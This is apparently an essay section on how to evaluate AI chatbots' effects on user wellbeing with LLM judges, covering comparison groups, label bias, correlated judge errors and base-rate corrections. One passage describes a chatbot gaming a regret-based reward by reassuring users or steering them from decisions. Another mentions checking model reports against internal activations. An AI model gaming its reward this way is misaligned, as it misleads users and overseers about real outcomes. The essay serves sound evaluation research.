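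An assessment can also wrongly blame an AI for harm. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold. A company with millions of users will always find many whose mental health got worse after they started using its product, and it needs a comparison group to tell whether the product contributed. A comparison group can also reveal a benefit that would otherwise be missed. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* found that the AI helped partly by protecting students against a decline in some positive feelings, so a study of its users alone might have found no change.

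A trial's comparison group determines what the trial can show. Both groups in Luettgau and colleagues' trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. Everyone in *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, also used a chatbot. The 992 participants sought relationship advice from it over five days, and for some of them it drew on personal information or earlier conversations. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how useful and competent they found it, came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Without the non-personalised version, the researchers could easily have credited personalisation with those changes. To learn how repeated use affects people's lives, they would have needed a group without a chatbot, like the people who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

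Amazon's customer-service study found that judges also do better with a record of what happened than with the conversation alone. For welfare, the record might include whether Dana has seen her sister this month, how she is sleeping, and how a friend of her choice thinks she is doing. The evaluator has to withhold some of this from the judge and use it to check the verdict. If the judge has already read Dana's diary, a verdict that agrees with the diary shows only that the judge summarised it correctly.

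### Testing the judge itself

An AI judge that approves of everything will look accurate if most users are fine, so the evaluator should also test it on conversations that clearly went badly, such as those that led to messages users later regretted. When Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened their customer-service chatbot, its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction scores hardly changed.

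Planted cases test only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Bodhwani and colleagues found that checking whether a conversation had run to its end caught every one that had stopped early. But the check missed 96.5% of the failures in their main set of conversations, because those had ended normally. Similarly, a judge that catches a chatbot encouraging self-harm may overlook one that gently agrees with Dana for months.

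Labels saying who produced a piece of work can influence a judge even when they reveal nothing about its quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then rated such sets from 1 to 7, with each set labelled as either the judge's own or another language model's. Sets the judge had chosen scored 4.92 when labelled as its own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. Sets chosen by other models scored 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels, so the true source made almost no difference. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own sets once the researchers had adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness.

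Hiding the name would therefore remove one bias. It may not be enough for conversations. Unlike a list of ingredients, a conversation has a style, so a judge could favour a related model without seeing its name. The evaluator also has to check for labels in unexpected places, such as file names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that judges gave identical texts different scores depending on the file name, and recommends scrambling such information before judging. Swapping the models' names instead of hiding them would measure how large the bias is. In a test described in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries written by the same model. Labelling one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of system moved 29% to 51% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, in the direction the labels favoured.

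An evaluator can reword a question to check whether the judge is responding to the user or to the phrasing. Phrasing strongly affected the answers in Anthropic's Insights pilot. The evaluator could ask "Is this user lonely?" and, separately, "Does this user have enough company?" If the judge answers yes to the first for 30% of users and yes to the second for 85%, it has contradicted itself about at least 15% of them. Repeating the same question wouldn't reveal this. Bodhwani and colleagues' judge was highly repeatable (0.87, where 1 is perfect), but they asked it the same question each time.

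Errors can also cancel out. If a judge overrates people in one country by a point and underrates people in another by the same amount, its average is right even though it is wrong about both countries. Results for one model also don't necessarily hold for another. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four models predict life satisfaction, three made their largest errors in Ethiopia, and the fourth, Gemma, made its largest in Mexico.

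Even for a single model, the kind of error an evaluator compares matters. Li and Ji listed the ten countries where GPT-4o mini best predicted people's answers and the ten where it best estimated the experiment's effects. Only three were on both lists. So an evaluator who checked predictions of life satisfaction country by country could still be badly wrong about where a chatbot was doing harm.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

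A company might reply that judges from three developers all agree that Dana is doing well. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, whether or not the user is doing well. One such verdict multiplies the odds that Dana is doing well by 9. If the judges make their mistakes independently, three verdicts multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. If they always make the same mistakes, three verdicts multiply the odds by only 9, the same as one verdict.

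Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' mistakes overlap when they pick the better of two answers. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of statistical information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges based on small open models made errors with an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Larger models were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the right answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

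Ignoring the overlap can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 comparisons and tested in each whether the ten judges significantly preferred one set of answers. On one type of question, they found a significant preference in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as separate evidence, but in 52% when they treated each comparison as one piece of evidence.

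Choosing judges from different developers offers limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' more recent tests, leading models from different developers overlapped about as much as different versions of Google's Gemini did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges and did worse than its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

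Shared training is a natural explanation for the overlap, since developers train their models on much of the same text and towards similar goals, but the evidence is incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preferences between answers, the models' errors became slightly less alike. This is evidence that training on preferences doesn't always make judges err together, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all large developers introduce by rewarding what users like. Such a bias could lead every judge to make the same mistake about Dana, taking her pleasure in her evenings for a good life.

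Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more varied but not necessarily better. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right slightly less often than a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%). They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which mistakes the judges share. For welfare, these would have to be cases of people whose state the evaluator knows from other evidence. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two judges contradict each other about Dana, at least one must be wrong.

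### When the harm is rare

Even an excellent judge can raise mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Sharma and colleagues reported severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.076% is the true rate of some severe harm. A judge catches 90% of cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations (its specificity), so it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. In a million conversations, the results would be:

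| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 684 | 76 | 760 |
| No severe harm | 999 | 998,241 | 999,240 |
| All | 1,683 | 998,317 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 0.168% of conversations, more than twice the true rate, and only 41% of its flags are right. An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct for this. If *p* is the true rate of harm and *q* is the share of conversations flagged, then *q* is made up of harmful conversations that the judge caught and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged:

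q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, *p* is (0.00168 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00076, the true rate of 0.076%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, using cases with known answers to estimate the two error rates.

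The trouble is that a tiny mistake about specificity ruins the estimate:

| False-alarm rate the evaluator assumes | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.132% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.076% |
| 0.15% | 0.020% |
| 0.20% | −0.035% |

If the judge correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations but the evaluator assumes 99.8%, the estimated rate of harm is negative, which is impossible. A much larger error in the assumed sensitivity has far less effect. Assuming that the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 0.086%.

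People would have to read an enormous number of conversations to measure the judge's specificity precisely enough to estimate the rate of harm. Even if they read 100,000 harmless conversations and the judge had flagged 100 of them, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.12%. The estimated rate of harm would be 0.098% if the false-alarm rate were 0.08%, and 0.054% if it were 0.12%.

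Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. The true rate equals the share of conversations flagged, multiplied by the share of flags that are right, divided by sensitivity. If people read 1,000 flagged conversations and found 406 harmful, and sensitivity were known to be 90%, the estimate would again be 0.076%, with a range of about 0.070% to 0.082%.

Reading the flagged conversations doesn't show what the judge missed. In the example, only about one unflagged conversation in 13,000 is harmful, so people would have to read tens of thousands to find even a few. Planted cases are a more practical way to estimate sensitivity, provided they are as hard to spot as real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault in conversations with a customer-service AI and flagged nothing in one set. The paper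 concludes that when the judge misses most faults, a flag rate near zero reveals almost nothing about how common they are.

Claude rated 0.076% of conversations as severe. If one in every 2,000 conversations was a false alarm and Claude caught 90% of the real cases, the true rate would be only 0.029%. The true rate could also be higher than 0.076%, because the filter that chose which conversations to rate kept slightly under 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of risk.

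A judge's error rates can change when the chatbot changes, so a company that reuses old figures for a new version may be misled. Suppose a new version does no more harm but writes more effusively, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. If the company corrected its results with the old figure, the rate of harm would seem to rise from 0.076% to 0.132%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, from a test of two models' answers to biology questions. The judges' error rates differed so much between the models that, for one judge, applying one set of rates to both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

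Fiedler recommends checking that sensitivity and specificity add up to well over 1, because the formula divides by their sum minus 1, and a small divisor magnifies every error. The judge in the example easily meets this condition, with a divisor of 0.899, but its estimate is still fragile because real cases are rarer than false alarms. Evaluators should therefore include their uncertainty about both error rates in the final estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so by redrawing the error rates at random 10,000 times and recalculating the estimate each time.

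### What people's own answers can settle

Dana's own answers are the best evidence of her feelings, her satisfaction with life and simple facts such as when she last saw her sister. They can't settle whether the chatbot caused a change or whether her choices are in her interest. Three influences can distort even her answers about her feelings and satisfaction.

A person's mood on the day can distort how they rate their life. Someone who usually gives it a 7 may give it a 5 after a bad night's sleep. Across thousands of people, good and bad days mostly cancel out, though any one person's score is still unreliable. They don't cancel out if everyone answers just after talking to the chatbot, because the conversation may have lifted their mood. An evaluator can reduce both problems by sending the questions at random times and asking each person more than once.

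Another problem is that people may want to please whoever is asking. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues had people chat with one of six language models, then had GPT-4o interview them about it. The participants' ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5. But their general comments were lukewarm, averaging 1.97 when a language model scored them as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3). Some of the gap may come from that scoring. The researchers also recruited only workers whose previous clients had approved at least 99% of their work, and these workers may have been reluctant to give anyone a low mark. Describing an experience seems to leave more room for criticism than choosing a number.

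People may also defend a product they are attached to. If Dana fears that a bad answer could lead the company to change or withdraw her chatbot, she has a reason to say she is doing well. The evaluator can reduce this bias by asking about her life first and mentioning AI only afterwards, and by having another organisation send the questions. Neither step would help if Dana has sincerely come to believe she is better off without her sister.

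### Established questionnaires

Anthropic wrote its own questions for its survey, but companies could use scales that psychologists have already tested for repeatability and for agreement with other evidence, such as reports from friends.

The Satisfaction With Life Scale, published in 1985, has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. It takes about a minute. People apply their own standards, so Dana would score well if she no longer minds losing her friends.

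The PERMA Profiler, from 2016, has 23 questions answered from 0 to 10. It has three questions each on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and eight more on negative emotion, health, loneliness and overall happiness. Dana might score high on positive emotion and low on relationships, which a single total would hide. But the Profiler is a self-report, so it measures how good her relationships seem to her.

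A scale is validated only for the way researchers tested it. If a language model reads Dana's chats and fills in the Satisfaction With Life Scale for her, decades of evidence about people's own answers don't show that the model's answers are valid. Both scales are also too broad to show the effect of one conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest using them for whole studies, along with questions about the specific decision or habit being studied, such as whether someone regrets leaving a job.

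### Following up, and training on the answers

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers ask consenting users how things turned out days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate their models and later, where the measures prove valid, to train them. In the most direct version, training would favour conversations that were followed by less regret or greater clarity. A cheaper version would train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use the predictions as rewards, which amounts to training a chatbot on an AI's assessments of welfare.

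They acknowledge the objection that such answers are sparse, biased and sensitive, but reply that companies already train on signals such as engagement. Those signals also affect people's lives, and nobody audits them. They want follow-ups to collect as little data as possible. Sparse answers are a serious problem, though. If 30% of users reply and 80% of those are doing well, the share of all users who are doing well could be between 24% and 94%, depending on how the people who didn't reply are doing. Developers can narrow this range by getting answers from a random sample of those people, for instance by offering payment.

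Using the answers for training creates a further danger, because Goodhart's law applies to them too. A chatbot rewarded for low regret could improve its score by helping people make better decisions, but also by reassuring them afterwards that they had chosen well, or by steering them away from any decision they might regret.

Developers could detect this by keeping some measures out of training. Suppose they reward a chatbot for users' answers about regret and reserve the PERMA Profiler and reports from friends for evaluation. Before training, a one-point improvement in regret came with a half-point improvement in relationships. If the same improvement in regret comes with no improvement in relationships after training, the chatbot has probably learned to change the answers without improving people's lives. Developers must not use the reserved measures to decide which version to release,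 because choosing the version with the best score is also a way of optimising for it.

### Beings that cannot speak

To assess the welfare of animals and infants, researchers have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence. They can watch behaviour, such as limping or guarding a wound, and measure physiology, such as heart rate and stress hormones. They can also run choice tests, which show what an animal prefers and how much effort it will make to get it. For example, researchers can offer hens two feeds, one containing a painkiller. If lame hens eat more of the medicated feed than healthy hens do, the painkiller probably relieves something unpleasant for them.

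Each kind of evidence can mislead. Prey animals may hide signs of pain. Stress hormones also rise with exercise and excitement. Animals choose according to what they can sense now, and may prefer a sweet feed that makes them ill later. But these errors have different causes, so agreement between the three kinds is much stronger evidence than agreement between three similar language models. If each sign is three times as likely in an animal in pain as in one that isn't, and the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of pain by 27. The combined evidence is weaker if one cause affects several signs, as when the stress of handling changes both posture and hormones. An AI's scores for posture and facial expression aren't independent either if they come from the same video.

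An experiment can provide better evidence than observation alone. To test a detector that reads pain from animals' faces, researchers could take animals that have had an operation and animals that haven't, and give some of each group a painkiller and the rest a dummy injection. The detector should give high scores only to animals that had the operation and no painkiller. If it also gives high scores to animals that had effective pain relief, it is probably detecting the anaesthetic or the wound. If the painkiller changes the scores of animals that had no operation, it is altering their faces in some way other than by relieving pain. Withholding pain relief for a test is hard to justify, so researchers would have to use animals that would otherwise go untreated, and relieve their pain as soon as they had taken the measurements.

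The same approach works to some extent for people. A man with advanced dementia can't rate his life, but carers can see which of two rooms he goes to, whether he eats, and whether he grows calmer when a particular visitor arrives. If Dana were in a coma, she would make no choices and show little behaviour, so an AI's assessment of how she was doing would be almost impossible to check.

### Who should run the checks

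Companies can run many tests of the judge themselves. Rewording questions, hiding names and planting bad cases are cheap enough to repeat whenever something changes. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating their more expensive comparison with real outcomes when a company changes the judge or the kinds of chatbot it is comparing, rather than on fixed dates. Anderson and colleagues want developers to rerun the same evaluations after every major update and to disclose what each mode of a chatbot is trained to achieve.

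Someone without a stake in the answer should decide what "doing well" means, follow up with users and check samples of the judge's verdicts, because a company could most easily get the result it wants at those steps. Universities, government institutes and independent auditors could do this, provided their fees don't depend on the result and the company can't block publication. On farms, the evaluator should be independent of both the farmer and the maker of the monitor. For patients, the evaluator should be independent of both the hospital and the insurer that saves money when treatment stops.

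Outsiders can do some of this without a company's data. The AI Security Institute recruited its own participants and gave them access to GPT-4o. But a trial built around one 20-minute conversation can't show what happens to someone like Dana, who has confided in a chatbot for months. To study such people, evaluators need several kinds of access:

- the judge itself, with its exact instructions and notice of any change to it
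- a random sample of all conversations, including short ones and those the judge didn't flag
- a way to link a user's conversations to her later answers, with her consent
- the power to assign willing users at random to different versions, or to a period without the chatbot
- every question the company asked the judge, including those whose results it didn't publish

To check whether a model's report about a user differs from what it has worked out, evaluators need access to the model's internal activations.

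Privacy is the main objection to giving outsiders this much access, and it is why nobody could read the conversations in Anthropic's Insights pilot. A reasonable compromise would be to let evaluators read conversations only from users who agree, work only on the company's secure computers, and take away only statistics. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, so the company should also provide summary statistics for both groups, such as how often they use the chatbot and how often the judge flags their conversations. If the two groups differ greatly, evaluators can't assume that the judge's error rates among those who agreed apply to everyone else.
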